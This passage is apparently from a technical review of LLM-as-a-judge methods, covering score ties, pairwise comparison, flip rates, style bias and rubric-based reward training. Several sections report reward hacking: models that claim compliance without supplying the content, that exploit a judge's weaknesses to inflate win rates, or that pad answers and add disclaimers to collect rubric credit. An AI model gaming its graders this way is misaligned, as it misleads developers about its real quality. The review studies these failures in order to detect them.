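|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 42.5 | 27.1 | 11.1 | 4.3 |
| Phi-4 14B | 62.2 | 39.7 | 13.3 | 9.2 |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 69.0 | 33.8 | 17.4 | 17.8 |
| Average of all 12 judges | 53.2 | 35.6 | 9.4 | 8.2 |

The ten-point scale broke about a third of the ties, but on average it ordered the newly separated pairs only slightly better than chance. Llama 3 70B did much better, and InternLM2.5 gained nothing. GPT-4's preferences are an imperfect standard, and many of the tied answers may have been close in quality. Even so, moving from five points to ten reduces ties but doesn't ensure that the newly separated pairs are ordered correctly.

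The probabilities a judge assigns to each possible score are a better source of detail. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the most likely judgement with the expected one, which is the average weighted by those probabilities, on two benchmarks of answer pairs with known preferences. The expected judgement was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. On a nine-point scale, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of the pairs in one benchmark, and its expected scores were right on 72% of those ties. For Llama-3.1-8B, the most likely scores tied on 35% of pairs, and the expected scores were right on 69% of them. So when a judge gave two answers the same score, its probabilities often still favoured one of them, usually the better one.

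Wang and colleagues also found that GPT-4o makes little use of a finer scale. When they used a 99-point scale instead of a nine-point one, its most likely scores tied slightly more often, on 20% of pairs. When they used its expected scores instead, rounded to the nearest whole number, only 3% of pairs tied.

Letting a judge reason before it grades, as is usually advised, can make expected scores less useful. After writing an explanation, the judge tends to put nearly all the probability on the grade that fits the explanation, so the expected score adds little to the most likely one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average spread of GPT-4o's score probabilities fell from 0.103 to 0.039 when it reasoned first. Across the settings in which judges gave scores, expected scores were more accurate without reasoning in 30 of 40 cases. *TrustJudge* asked its judges for a short explanation before the grade,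 so its expected scores may have been less informative than they could have been.

Some judges don't have usable probabilities. In tests by Girrbach and colleagues, expected scores raised average accuracy on pairs from 76% to 80% for Llama 3.3 70B, but lowered it from 74% to 64% for Qwen3 14B. Prometheus, a model trained as a judge, didn't follow the prompt and produced no usable scores. For such models, the researchers trained a small classifier on the judge's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading the answer. This raised Qwen3 14B's accuracy to 78%, so its activations contained information about which answer was better that its output probabilities didn't reflect.

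### What direct comparison recovers from tied scores

In Landesberg's best-of-n study, GPT-5 used only about 20 different values on its scale from 0 to 100. The study covered 5,000 prompts with four ordinary candidate answers each, and the judge had to pick the best one. All the candidates came from large Llama models, and three of the four came from the same 70B model under one of two system prompts, so they were about as close in quality as answers from a trained model and its base might be.

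The judge gave equal scores to 66.5% of the pairs. The reference labels, which rated answer quality on a continuous scale, tied on 16.1%. On about 99% of prompts, the top-scoring answer shared its score with at least one other, and the choice between them came down to chance. Landesberg measures the cost as recovery, the share of the possible improvement over random choice that the judge achieves:

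$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{quality of the judge's picks} - \text{quality of random picks}}{\text{quality of the best answers} - \text{quality of random picks}}$$

GPT-5's single scores recovered 21.0%. Their correlation with the reference labels over all answers was 0.47, which many developers would find acceptable. Most of that correlation came from differences between prompts. The scores and labels were both low for every answer on some prompts and high for every answer on others. The choice is between answers to the same prompt, and there the correlation was 0.27.

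On the 7,000 pairs that GPT-5 judged both ways, direct comparison raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. On the 3,662 pairs where the scores tied but the reference labels favoured one answer, direct comparison named a winner 97.9% of the time, with 78.5% accuracy. Accuracy was lowest (66.3%) where the labels were close and highest (94.1%) where they were far apart. A developer whose trained model and base model get the same high scores therefore has good reason to take a clear pairwise preference for the base seriously. The overall recovery figures are somewhat inflated for both methods, because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer that was easy to spot.

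It's harder to say whether the scores failed because they were coarse. Landesberg tested this by rounding the scores to 20 levels, found that nothing changed, and concluded that coarse scores were not the full explanation. But the judge was already using about 20 values, so the rounding could hardly have changed anything. In a more informative experiment on 500 prompts, averaging five scores for each answer cut ties for first place from 99% to 29%, but raised the accuracy of the judge's picks only from 48.4% to 51.4%. If ties had been the main problem, breaking them should have helped much more. Some of the gain from direct comparison probably came from letting the judge see both answers at once.

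Direct comparison didn't always do better than single scores, either. In a stricter test, GPT-4.1-mini compared all six pairs among four answers on 100 prompts and recovered 12.3%, while its single scores recovered 26.2%. On 40 prompts, GPT-5 recovered 68.6% with comparisons and 79.8% with single scores. These samples are small, and GPT-5's single scores did so much better here than in the main study that the conditions can't have been equivalent. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a judge is right when it prefers one of two answers with tied scores.

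Coarse scores can also weaken training if developers use them to choose the data. *TrustJudge* used a judge to score several answers to each of 5,000 questions, trained models to prefer the higher-scoring ones, and measured each model's win rate against a fixed set of reference answers. Llama-3.1-8B's win rate was 20.93% when the training pairs came from five-point scores and 24.16% when they came from expected scores on a 100-point scale. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 15.09% and 18.76%. The paper gives Llama's gain over the five-point version as 16.21 points, but that is the gain over the model before this training. After a correction for answer length, the advantage of the finer scores shrank to 1.4 points for Llama and 1.7 for Qwen, so part of it came from longer answers.

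### Full marks for missing content

Rubric scores can crowd near the top even when the rubric allows many different totals, because the judge may too easily mark individual criteria as met. For example, in *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained small models to answer science questions, using rubric scores as the reward. The judge, Qwen3-32B, decided whether an answer met each criterion.

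Before this training, the researchers taught one model to imitate complete answers written by a larger model that had seen the rubric. The other model wrote its own answers and learned from the larger model's probabilities for each next token. After 600 steps of training on the rubric reward, the two models had average scores of 0.830 and 0.894 out of 1. A developer would conclude from these scores that both models were good and differed little.

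Many of the first model's answers had almost no content. One question asked for a derivation of the Boltzmann distribution, which gives the probability of each state of a physical system, under a constraint on how close particles could be. The first model's answer contained claims that it presented the derivation, was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric criteria, but it didn't include the derivation. The judge gave it 1.000. The second model's answer included formulas and got 0.648.

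A search for telltale words and phrases flagged 75.2% of the first model's answers and 1.7% of the second's. The same judge then graded the flagged answers again, with an instruction not to give credit for mere claims of correctness or compliance. The first model's average fell from 0.830 to 0.404, and the second's from 0.894 to 0.889, which widened the gap between them from 0.064 to 0.485.

A finer scale would have done little here, because the rubric's many weighted criteria could already produce a wide range of scores. The error was in the judge's true-or-false decisions, and expected scores would have helped only if the judge had been unsure of them. The remedy was to change the judge's instructions. The researchers didn't compare these answers in pairs, so the case doesn't show whether direct comparison would have exposed the empty answers.

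The model also learns nothing from a prompt when all its sampled answers get full marks, however much they differ. The training method samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. When all the scores are equal, no answer is above average.

### How much of the mismatch coarse scores explain

In the *TrustJudge* results, finer scores removed between a fifth and a third of the conflicts, depending on the judge. For GPT-4o, 22.60% of pairs still conflicted. This net reduction can hide an increase in reversals. Suppose a judge's five-point scores tie on 20 of 100 pairs, and direct comparison picks a winner on all 20. Expected scores break the ties and match the comparison on 14 of them. The conflict ratio falls by 14 percentage points, but the other six ties have become reversals.

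Finer scores also create conflicts when the comparison ends in a tie, because two expected scores are almost never exactly equal. Under the paper's definition, nearly every tied comparison therefore conflicts with the scores. Developers can set a tolerance and treat scores closer than that as equal. But without separate counts of reversals and both kinds of tie conflict, we can't tell whether the remaining conflict rates of 14.89% and 22.60% reflect serious contradictions in the judges' verdicts or mostly answers they judged equally good.

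In tests by Wang and colleagues, when GPT-4o didn't reason first, its most likely scores were right on 84.0% of the pairs in one benchmark, and its most likely pairwise verdicts on 89.7%. Using expected values for both raised these figures to 88.0% and 90.5%. The gap between the methods shrank from 5.7 points to 2.5, so for this judge and these pairs, more than half of the disadvantage of single scores came from discarding the probabilities. For the smaller judges, single scores were often more accurate than pairwise verdicts to begin with.

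The benefit also depends on the task. *TrustJudge* also tested three smaller judges on eight kinds of prompt, using only the five-point scale. Expected scores lowered the average conflict ratio only from 23.32% to 20.63%. When Qwen2.5-7B judged writing, they raised it from 20.95% to 30.00%.

Asking about one quality at a time didn't make scores and direct comparisons agree more often. When the researchers had judges assess factuality, coherence and helpfulness separately, Llama-3.1-70B had an average conflict ratio of 52.20% with ordinary scores and 41.47% with the finer ones. These rates were higher than in the main test, but that test used different answers, so the increase may reflect pairs that were closer in quality.

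All the judges in *TrustJudge* are now old, but Landesberg's study includes the newer GPT-5.2. On a sample of 500 prompts, GPT-5.2's single scores had a within-prompt correlation of 0.70 with the reference labels and recovered 69.4% of the possible gain, compared with 0.23 and 18.6% for Llama-3.3-70B. A stronger judge can evidently tell similar answers apart much better when scoring them one at a time. Landesberg doesn't report a conflict ratio for these judges, so the study doesn't show how often GPT-5.2's scores would still disagree with its own comparisons.

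## Forced choices between answers of nearly equal quality

Direct comparison can reveal differences between answers that received the same score, but a judge may also name a winner only because the prompt asks for one. If the base model wins most of the pairs with tied scores, the cause could be chance or a style the judge prefers.

### The same comparison fifty times

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested how consistent such preferences are. The study used 29 questions, from coding to ethics, each with one answer from GPT-4o-mini and one from the larger GPT-4o. Yagubyan chose pairs in which both answers were good. Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared each pair 50 times, with the answers in random order. They also scored each answer alone 50 times, from 1 to 10.

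Both models' answers averaged above 9. The two answers to a question differed in mean score by an average of 0.19 points when GPT-4o-mini judged them and 0.36 when GPT-4.1-mini did. Across the 29 questions, neither judge scored one model's answers significantly higher than the other's (p = 0.827 and 0.126). Yet when the judges compared the answers directly, they usually picked a winner, even though the prompt allowed a tie. A tie was the most common verdict on three questions for GPT-4.1-mini and on none for GPT-4o-mini.

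The judges' verdicts on the same pair also varied between runs. On average, 13.3% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and 13.9% of GPT-4.1-mini's differed from the judge's most common verdict on that pair. A minority of questions accounted for most of this variation. GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict all 50 times on eight questions, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on ten. Each judge also had eight questions on which more than 20% of its verdicts differed from its most common one. On one reasoning question, GPT-4.1-mini gave its most common verdict in only 44% of runs.

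The data don't quite establish Yagubyan's conclusion that comparison amplifies quality differences that don't exist. The significance test pools all the questions, so a lead for GPT-4o on one question can cancel a lead for GPT-4o-mini on another. Repeated scores for one answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, so the difference between two averages of 50 scores has a standard error of about 0.12. A gap of 0.36 is three times that. On many questions, one answer probably did score slightly higher, and a unanimous verdict may reflect the same small preference. A developer who scores each answer only once would not see it, because the difference between two single scores has a margin of error of about ±1.7 points.

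The paper's evidence of position bias is also ambiguous. It reports that GPT-4o-mini favoured the answer shown first, based on "A" winning on 21 of 29 questions, but it uses "A" both for the first answer shown and for the answer that GPT-4o-mini wrote. If the second meaning applies, GPT-4o-mini preferred its own answers, even though GPT-4o's averaged 9.4 against 9.3 across both judges. That would be a small example of a model scoring higher but losing the direct comparison.

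### Measuring a flip rate

To measure a flip rate, a developer gives the judge the same prompt and the same two answers many times, with the settings used in the real evaluation. Yagubyan defines the flip rate for one pair as

$$FR = 1 - \frac{\max(n_A, n_B, n_{\text{tie}})}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of runs and the other terms count each verdict. If the base model's answer wins 30 of 50 runs, the trained model's wins 14 and six are ties, the flip rate is 1 − 30/50, or 40%. The average over all prompts is the judge's flip rate for that evaluation.

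Other papers define flip rate differently. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare answers from two smaller Gemini models ten times on each of 50 prompts. The researchers set the judge's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks each word, to zero. They report a flip rate of 6.4%, apparently the share of all pairs of runs that disagree. Under that definition, an 8–2 split over ten runs has a flip rate of 36%, while Yagubyan's formula gives 20%. The judge was unanimous on 80% of the prompts, and the same model won overall in all ten runs.

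A zero temperature helped in Yagubyan's study too. It cut the flip rate to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

A judge that always picks the first answer gives the same verdict every time a comparison is repeated in the same order, so repetition alone does not reveal position bias. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how stable the verdicts of 14 judges were when comparisons were repeated and when the order of the answers was swapped, using MT-Bench and another set of answer pairs called JudgeBench. In the table, repeat reliability is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when repeated runs agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. The order-swap columns give the share of pairs on which the verdict changed when the answers were swapped.

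| Judge | Repeat reliability, MT-Bench | Order-swap flips, MT-Bench | Order-swap flips, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.959 | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.932 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 3.5% | 2.0% |

Of all 14 judges on MT-Bench, Qwen 3 8B was the most likely to give the same verdict when it judged the same pair again, but it was also the most sensitive to the order of the answers. The best recent judges are largely free of this sensitivity on these two test sets, though GPT-5.4 still changed its verdict on about one pair in ten when the order was swapped.

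Random flips tend to shrink a real lead rather than create one. Suppose a judge's usual verdict favours the base model on 60 of 100 prompts, each verdict has a 13.6% chance of flipping, and there are no ties. A single run would then be expected to show

$$60 \times 0.864 + 40 \times 0.136 \approx 57$$

wins for the base model. The count would vary between runs with a standard deviation of about 3.4 wins. The choice of prompts adds further uncertainty. A result of 58 wins out of 100 has a margin of about ±10 points, including the effect of random flips, so it doesn't show that the judge prefers the base model. With 1,000 prompts, the margin would be about ±3 points, even with a single verdict on each.

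Flips matter more when a developer examines individual pairs. Even if a judge's usual verdict matched its scores on every pair, a 13.6% flip rate would make a single comparison appear to contradict the scores on about one pair in seven. Repeating the comparison helps, but slowly. In Yagubyan's data, one verdict matched the majority of 50 in 86.6% of cases, and the majority of 11 verdicts matched it in 95%. On the 15 least stable questions, it took 15 verdicts to reach 90% agreement.

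A judge's majority verdict can be wrong even when it is stable across repeated runs. On one question, GPT-4o-mini chose the same answer in all 50 runs, while GPT-4.1-mini chose the other in 90% of its runs. The two judges' majority verdicts differed on seven of the 29 questions. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning changed the majority verdict in five of 20 tests.

Scores also vary between runs, so a reversal can come from either the scores or the direct comparison. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a judge called Jev checked chemistry answers against rubric criteria five times. About 3% of its verdicts changed at least once, always when it estimated a nearly 50% chance that the answer met the criterion. Another judge, Luna, gave the same result again for 71 of 82 judgements on graded scales.

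### Style that only counts in comparison

Repeating a comparison can't remove a judge's preference for an irrelevant feature. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested how much three such features affected individual scores and direct comparisons: an assertive tone, needlessly complex wording, and flattery. The judges were two small and two large models from the Llama and Qwen families. The researchers combined each judge's probabilities from both answer orders, so position bias is unlikely to explain the results.

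One experiment used 400 prompts, each with three formatting instructions that a program could check, such as a fixed number of paragraphs. GPT-4 wrote an answer that followed all three and then reworded it to add one of the irrelevant features. The researchers told the judges to consider only the formatting, on which the two versions were equal. When the judges scored each answer separately, the two versions tied on 84.6% to 93.2% of pairs, depending on the judge. In direct comparison, they declared a tie on only 2.4% to 7.3% of pairs and often chose the reworded version.

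In a second experiment, the researchers took pairs of existing answers to MT-Bench questions and recorded which answer each judge preferred. They then had a model rewrite the losing answer in one of the three styles without changing its facts or correcting its mistakes. The table shows how often the rewritten answer then won, averaged over the four judges.

| Feature added to the losing answer | Separate scores | Direct comparison |
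|---|---|---|
| Assertive tone | 9.0% | 35.5% |
| Complex wording | 9.25% | 35.2% |
| Flattery | 9.7% | 34.9% |

Because the rates were similar across features, it is unclear how much the features themselves mattered. The experiment had no neutral rewrite for comparison, so some of the 35% may come from rewording of any kind. The judges were also assessing overall quality, so they could reasonably prefer a clearer and more confident answer.

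Another objection to the tied scores in the first experiment is that a judge giving nearly every compliant answer a 7 out of 7 will resist irrelevant features but also miss relevant ones. Tripathi and colleagues partly answer this with a third test, in which they made an answer assertive after breaking one, two or all three of its formatting instructions. The two large judges then had to choose between this answer and a plain one that followed all three. The assertive tone sharply reduced the accuracy of direct comparison when the answer broke one or two instructions, but hardly changed the accuracy of separate scores. For formatting rules, at least, the separate scores were more robust and still reflected differences in quality.

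Tripathi and colleagues attribute the effect to how comparison draws attention to small differences. A judge that checks whether a single answer has three paragraphs and some bullet points has little reason to consider its tone. If two answers both follow the instructions, the judge still has to choose one, and tone may be the most visible difference between them.

Judges may also be inconsistent because they change their criteria from pair to pair. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had judges write a rubric for each question and use it for every pair of answers to that question. The share of pairs on which the verdict depended on the order of the answers fell by 16.1%. Shifting criteria therefore seem to cause some of the inconsistency, but most of it remained.

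Landesberg found that direct comparison usually picked the better answer when scores tied, but that finding covers only pairs in which one answer was better according to the reference labels. Tripathi and colleagues deliberately made their answers equal. The two results are compatible, because a judge can do well on Landesberg's pairs and still pick a winner without good reason when the answers are equal.

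Pairs with tied scores usually include some where one answer is slightly better and some where the two are equal. Suppose the scores tie on 100 pairs. The trained model's answer is slightly better in 40 of them, and the answers are equal in the other 60. The judge correctly picks the trained model in 31 of the 40. In the 60 equal pairs, it picks the base model 45 times because it is biased toward that model's more confident tone. The base model wins 54 of the 100 comparisons, even though none of its answers is better.

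### How much close pairs matter

Feng and colleagues measured how much less consistent judges become when answers are close in quality. They collected six answers to each of 650 questions. In the easy version, the answers came from six models of very different ability, and in the hard version they all came from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Swapping the order of the answers changed the verdict of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent judge, on 7.2% of easy pairs and 25.0% of hard pairs. For GPT-5-Chat, the figures were 14.3% and 43.6%. When different people judged the two orders, their verdicts also conflicted more often on hard pairs (33.2%) than on easy ones (14.5%).

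The judges' scores and comparisons also agreed much less on the hard pairs. The answer with the higher score won the comparison in 46% to 78% of easy cases, depending on the judge, but in only 20% to 42% of hard ones. The main cause seems more likely to be tied scores than unstable comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared answers far more consistently than Llama-3.1-8B, yet its scores and comparisons agreed less often on the hard pairs (32.5% against 40.3%). Feng and colleagues attribute the disagreement to poorly calibrated scoring and regard comparison as better grounded, but their own figures show that comparisons are unstable on these pairs.

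Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that this kind of inconsistency does little harm when the aim is to rank many texts. They use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each text $i$ a strength $\theta_i$ and sets the probability that it beats text $j$ at

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)}}$$

When two texts differ in strength by 0.1, the stronger one wins 52.5% of the time, so a win for the weaker text is unsurprising and barely affects the estimated ranking. When they differ by 3, the stronger text should win 95% of the time, so a win for the weaker text is strong evidence that the judge has made a mistake.

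They tested this with six fairly small judges on 200 school reading texts and 200 student essays that people had already rated. When the order was swapped, Gemma-3-4B kept its verdict on only 22% of the reading-text pairs and 9% of the closest ones, while GPT-5.4-nano kept its verdict on 78%. Yet the two judges' rankings matched the human one about equally well, with correlations of 0.676 and 0.691. Across the judges and both sets of texts, consistency on the pairs that were furthest apart predicted ranking accuracy well, with a correlation of 0.897, while consistency over all pairs predicted it less well, at 0.559. With only 12 data points, the weaker correlation could be due to chance, but overall consistency could also matter moderately.

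This result is less reassuring when comparing a trained model with its base. A ranking of 200 texts includes many pairs that differ clearly in quality, and these determine most of the order. A trained model and its base are only two competitors, often close in quality on most prompts. Random flips in the judge's choices average out over many prompts, but a consistent preference doesn't. Brocai and Becker point out that a judge can decide close pairs by an irrelevant feature such as length and still produce a good overall ranking. The same judge could easily misjudge two similar models, and the researchers themselves say that close pairs matter more when models perform similarly.

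### Ties between good and bad answers

Recording a tie when a judge's verdict changes with the order of the answers prevents some false wins, but it can also hide real differences. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) as judges, using passages from a search engine benchmark that people had already graded for relevance to a query. The models compared passages of different grades in both orders and had to choose one each time. The researchers recorded a tie when the two choices conflicted.

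The judges tied on 24% to 45% of pairs, depending on the judge and the year of the benchmark. Even when one passage was among the best for the query and the other was irrelevant, the judges tied in nearly a third of cases. Yu and colleagues interpret these ties as the judges treating the passages as equally relevant. But on about three quarters of the tied pairs, the judge put more than 95% probability on its choice in both orders, which looks more like a strong preference for a position than a judgment of equal relevance.

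When a judge picked the same passage in both orders, it was right 85% to 93% of the time. This is further evidence that comparison can detect real differences, although some of these differences were large. Ties have a big effect on the win rate. In the results for Qwen-3-8B on the 2019 benchmark, the judge chose the more relevant passage in both orders on 50.6% of pairs, chose the less relevant one on 4.0%, and contradicted itself on 45.4%, which are the ties. The more relevant passages had a win rate of 73.3% if a tie counts as half a win and 92.7% without the ties, although human assessors had preferred them in every pair.

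A win rate near 50% can mean that two models are equally good, or that the judge can't tell them apart. The share of verdicts that change when the answers are shown in the opposite order helps distinguish these cases. If that share is high, a judge that is less sensitive to order may find a clear winner from the same answers.

### Win rate as a training target

The win rate is even less trustworthy when developers train a model to score well with a judge. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Llama-3.1-8B using a judge's scores as the reward. They tested it on Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. On the creative writing prompts, the small model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which placed it above much stronger models such as Gemini 2.5.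 A version trained with a pairwise judge scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, about level with OpenAI's o3.

The researchers examined 100 of the first model's answers to their own test prompts and found that it had learned to exploit weaknesses in the judge instead of doing what users asked, so the answers didn't deserve these results. The exploit also worked on GPT-4.1, which the model had never trained against, and on Arena-Hard, which used different prompts and compared answers instead of scoring them. So agreement between two judges, or between scores and comparisons, is weak evidence of quality if they share the same weakness.

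Reward hacking of this kind favours the trained model, because the base model hasn't had the chance to learn what this judge rewards. An exploit is therefore a less likely explanation for a win by the base model than for one by the trained model. But earlier training may have taught the base model a style that judges prefer, which could explain its win. Liu and colleagues found the problem by reading the answers. Their judge failed to detect it even after they changed its instructions to try to make it resist the exploit.

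## Medical and science models that win with the rubric and lose without it

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small model on rubric scores and compared it with its base model, both with and without the rubric. In their medical run with a strong grader, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the base model on 78.4%. The same three language models judged both times, so differences between judges can't explain the result.

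The study considers two faults that could explain why the trained models win with the rubric and lose without it. The grader that supplied the training reward may have given credit for criteria the answers didn't meet, or the rubric may have left out qualities that matter, such as precision, relevance and concision. A better grader would fix the first fault but not the second.

### Training on rubric scores

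The base model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model from Alibaba with 7 billion parameters. The researchers did four separate training runs, using either medical or science questions and either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI). For each question, the model wrote 16 answers of up to 2,000 tokens. The grader marked every criterion as met or not met, and the rubric score served as the reward.

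The questions and rubrics came from a public dataset described in *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Language models wrote its rubrics with access to a reference answer, merged drafts from several models, and then added harder criteria to separate excellent answers from exceptional ones. Medical questions have more than 30 criteria on average. Li and colleagues also tried adding penalties for mistakes, but dropped them because a model trained without penalties scored higher (66.2 against 63.2) on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. They attribute the lower score with penalties to the grader's poor accuracy on negative criteria.

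In one question from the dataset, a patient who recently had a cast removed after ankle surgery asks why the foot turns red when it is on the floor. The rubric gives 10 points for explaining that gravity and changes in circulation after surgery are the likely cause, 10 for listing urgent warning signs, and 9 for advising the patient to tell the surgeon. A short answer could cover all three and earn 29 points. It could earn another 28 by mentioning inflammation (7), the effect of the cast on the muscles that pump blood (6), nerves (5), the benefits of physical therapy (5) and safe self-care (5). None of these eight criteria deducts points for wordiness or unrelated mistakes in the extra text.

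### Credit for criteria the answer does not meet

To find grading errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 apply the same rubrics with the same instructions. On answers from the base model, the weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the majority of this panel on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. The strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92.1% in both fields. GPT-4o-mini also wrongly gave credit more often, in 10.3% of its medical decisions and 19.8% of its science decisions, compared with 4.8% and 5.5% for GPT-OSS-120B.

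The weak grader's errors became more common during training. Early in the medical run, all three panel judges rejected about 39% of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly credited. By the end, they rejected roughly 64%. The rise was similar for versions of the base model with 14 and 32 billion parameters, so the problem wasn't limited to a small model.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of grading errors in training, offers an explanation. Random errors mostly slow learning, but a model can learn to trigger predictable errors that earn rewards. A grader's accuracy on the base model's answers can therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy later in training.

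Mahmoud and colleagues found that the weak grader made three common kinds of error: it treated a criterion as fully met when the answer met only part of it, inferred a statement that the answer never made, or accepted a related idea in place of the required one. In one case, a criterion required at least three items with an explanation of each, and the grader gave full credit for several relevant examples without checking that there were at least three or that each was explained.

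The grading instructions allow credit for some partial answers. In one of the paper's examples, an answer about saving electricity at home mentions only LED bulbs but still meets a criterion that asks for practical steps "such as" lowering the thermostat, using LED bulbs and unplugging idle devices. Giving credit would have been an error if the criterion had required all three steps.

In the medical run with the weak grader, the panel's average score rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250, then fell to 0.360 by step 450, even though the training reward peaked much later. HealthBench scores rose from 0.214 to 0.293, then fell to 0.277, losing 19% of the gain, although the paper's text gives 25%. With the strong grader, the score reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

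As a partial check on the panel, medical and science experts labelled about 3,200 decisions in each field. The researchers compared the graders' decisions with these labels using macro-F1, which weights accuracy on met and unmet criteria equally and has a maximum of 100. The panel judges scored between 79.4 and 81.3. The strong training grader scored just over 80 in both fields, so it agreed with the experts about as well as the panel did. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 on medicine and 74.5 on science. The labels covered answers from older GPT-4 models, so they don't show how well the panel judged answers from a model trained to earn rubric credit.

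The researchers also found a way to detect the decline without the panel. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probability it assigned to those answers when given only the question. This gap should shrink as the model learns to satisfy the rubric without seeing it. In the weak-grader medical run, the gap was smallest at step 250, the same step at which the panel's score peaked. The measure can help developers decide when to stop training, but it can't reveal that the rubric is incomplete, because it treats an answer written to satisfy the rubric as the ideal.

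### The same models with and without the rubric

To test the rubric itself, the researchers compared the final model from the strong-grader medical run with the base model on 500 prompts. The panel judged their answers in two ways.

With the rubric, the judges decided which criteria each answer met, and the answer with the higher rubric score apparently won. Without it, they saw the question and both answers, and rated each answer from 1 to 7 on completeness, factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and safety. They then gave each answer an overall rating on the same scale, and this rating did not have to be the average of the other five. The researchers showed the judges every pair in both orders and averaged the ratings.

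The table shows how often the two methods agreed, using the majority verdict of the three judges. It leaves out the 68 prompts where either method produced a tie.

| | Without the rubric, base model wins | Without the rubric, trained model wins |
|---|---|---|
| With the rubric, base model wins | 51 | 8 |
| With the rubric, trained model wins | 304 | 69 |

The trained model won with the rubric and lost without it on 304 of the 432 remaining prompts (70.4%). In this table, the trained model won 86.3% of the prompts with the rubric, and the base model won 82.2% without it. Requiring all three judges to agree leaves 255 prompts and raises these figures to 91.4% and 84.7%. The paper's main figures of 85.8% and 78.4% match neither count, probably because ties were counted differently, but the paper doesn't explain how. Each judge individually preferred the base model on 68% to 73% of prompts.

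The judges appear to have scored answers separately with the rubric and compared them side by side without it. If so, the format changed as well as the rubric. But in the studies by Bansal and colleagues and by Dsouza and Kovatchev, separate scoring and side-by-side comparison gave opposite winners on only 9% to 14% of pairs, compared with 72% here. The change of format is therefore unlikely to explain most of the disagreement.

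In the science run with the strong grader, the trained model's win rate without the rubric was 37.6%, the closest to 50% among the four runs. GPT-5.4 seems to have been the only judge for this figure, and the paper doesn't state how ties were counted.

For each run, the next table shows how the average overall rating changed from the base model to the trained model when the judge didn't use the rubric. It also shows how much longer the answers became.

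| Training run | Length compared with the base model | Change in overall rating |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, weak grader | 4.1 times | −2.26 |
| Medical, strong grader | 2.8 times | −0.95 |
| Science, weak grader | 2.4 times | −1.65 |
| Science, strong grader | 1.6 times | −0.31 |

The paper describes the strong grader as roughly halving the decline, but its figures show larger reductions of 58% in medicine and 81% in science. Most of the decline in these runs therefore seems to come from grading errors that a better grader can prevent. The strong grader still made some errors, so the rest of the decline can't all be attributed to the rubric. But those errors can't explain why the trained model won with the rubric, because the panel did its own grading and still gave that model the higher score.

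### What the rubric rewarded

The ratings for each quality suggest what the rubric missed. These are the averages of the three judges in the strong-grader medical run.

| Quality | Base model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
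| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The trained model improved only on completeness. To see whether the rubrics encouraged this, the researchers used a language model to classify all 12,956 criteria for the 500 prompts. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a warning or a clear layout, made up 90.2% of the total weight, while those that check for errors or other faults made up 8.6%.

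Training raised the weighted share of criteria that the answers satisfied from 29.2% to 42.7%. Almost all of this gain came from the first group, where the share rose from 27.6% to 42.5%. In the second group, it fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor, improved the most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. A model can add much the same disclaimer to many medical answers, so this is an easy way to gain points. Specific factual statements, which carried almost half the weight, rose only from 21.1% to 33.7%.

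The answers also grew from an average of 2,086 characters to 5,778. Among the trained model's answers to a given prompt, those that satisfied more criteria of the first kind were usually longer (correlation 0.525). For criteria that check for faults, the correlation was practically zero.

A rubric can encourage long answers even if the grader doesn't value length for its own sake. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), longer answers to the same question tended to score higher with all six judges. But one group of writers produced answers about 2.3 times as long as another group's, and their average scores were almost equal (0.868 and 0.875). The judges were rewarding the criteria an answer covered, and covering more criteria usually takes more words. When the score is a sum, extra coverage can also make up for faults elsewhere.

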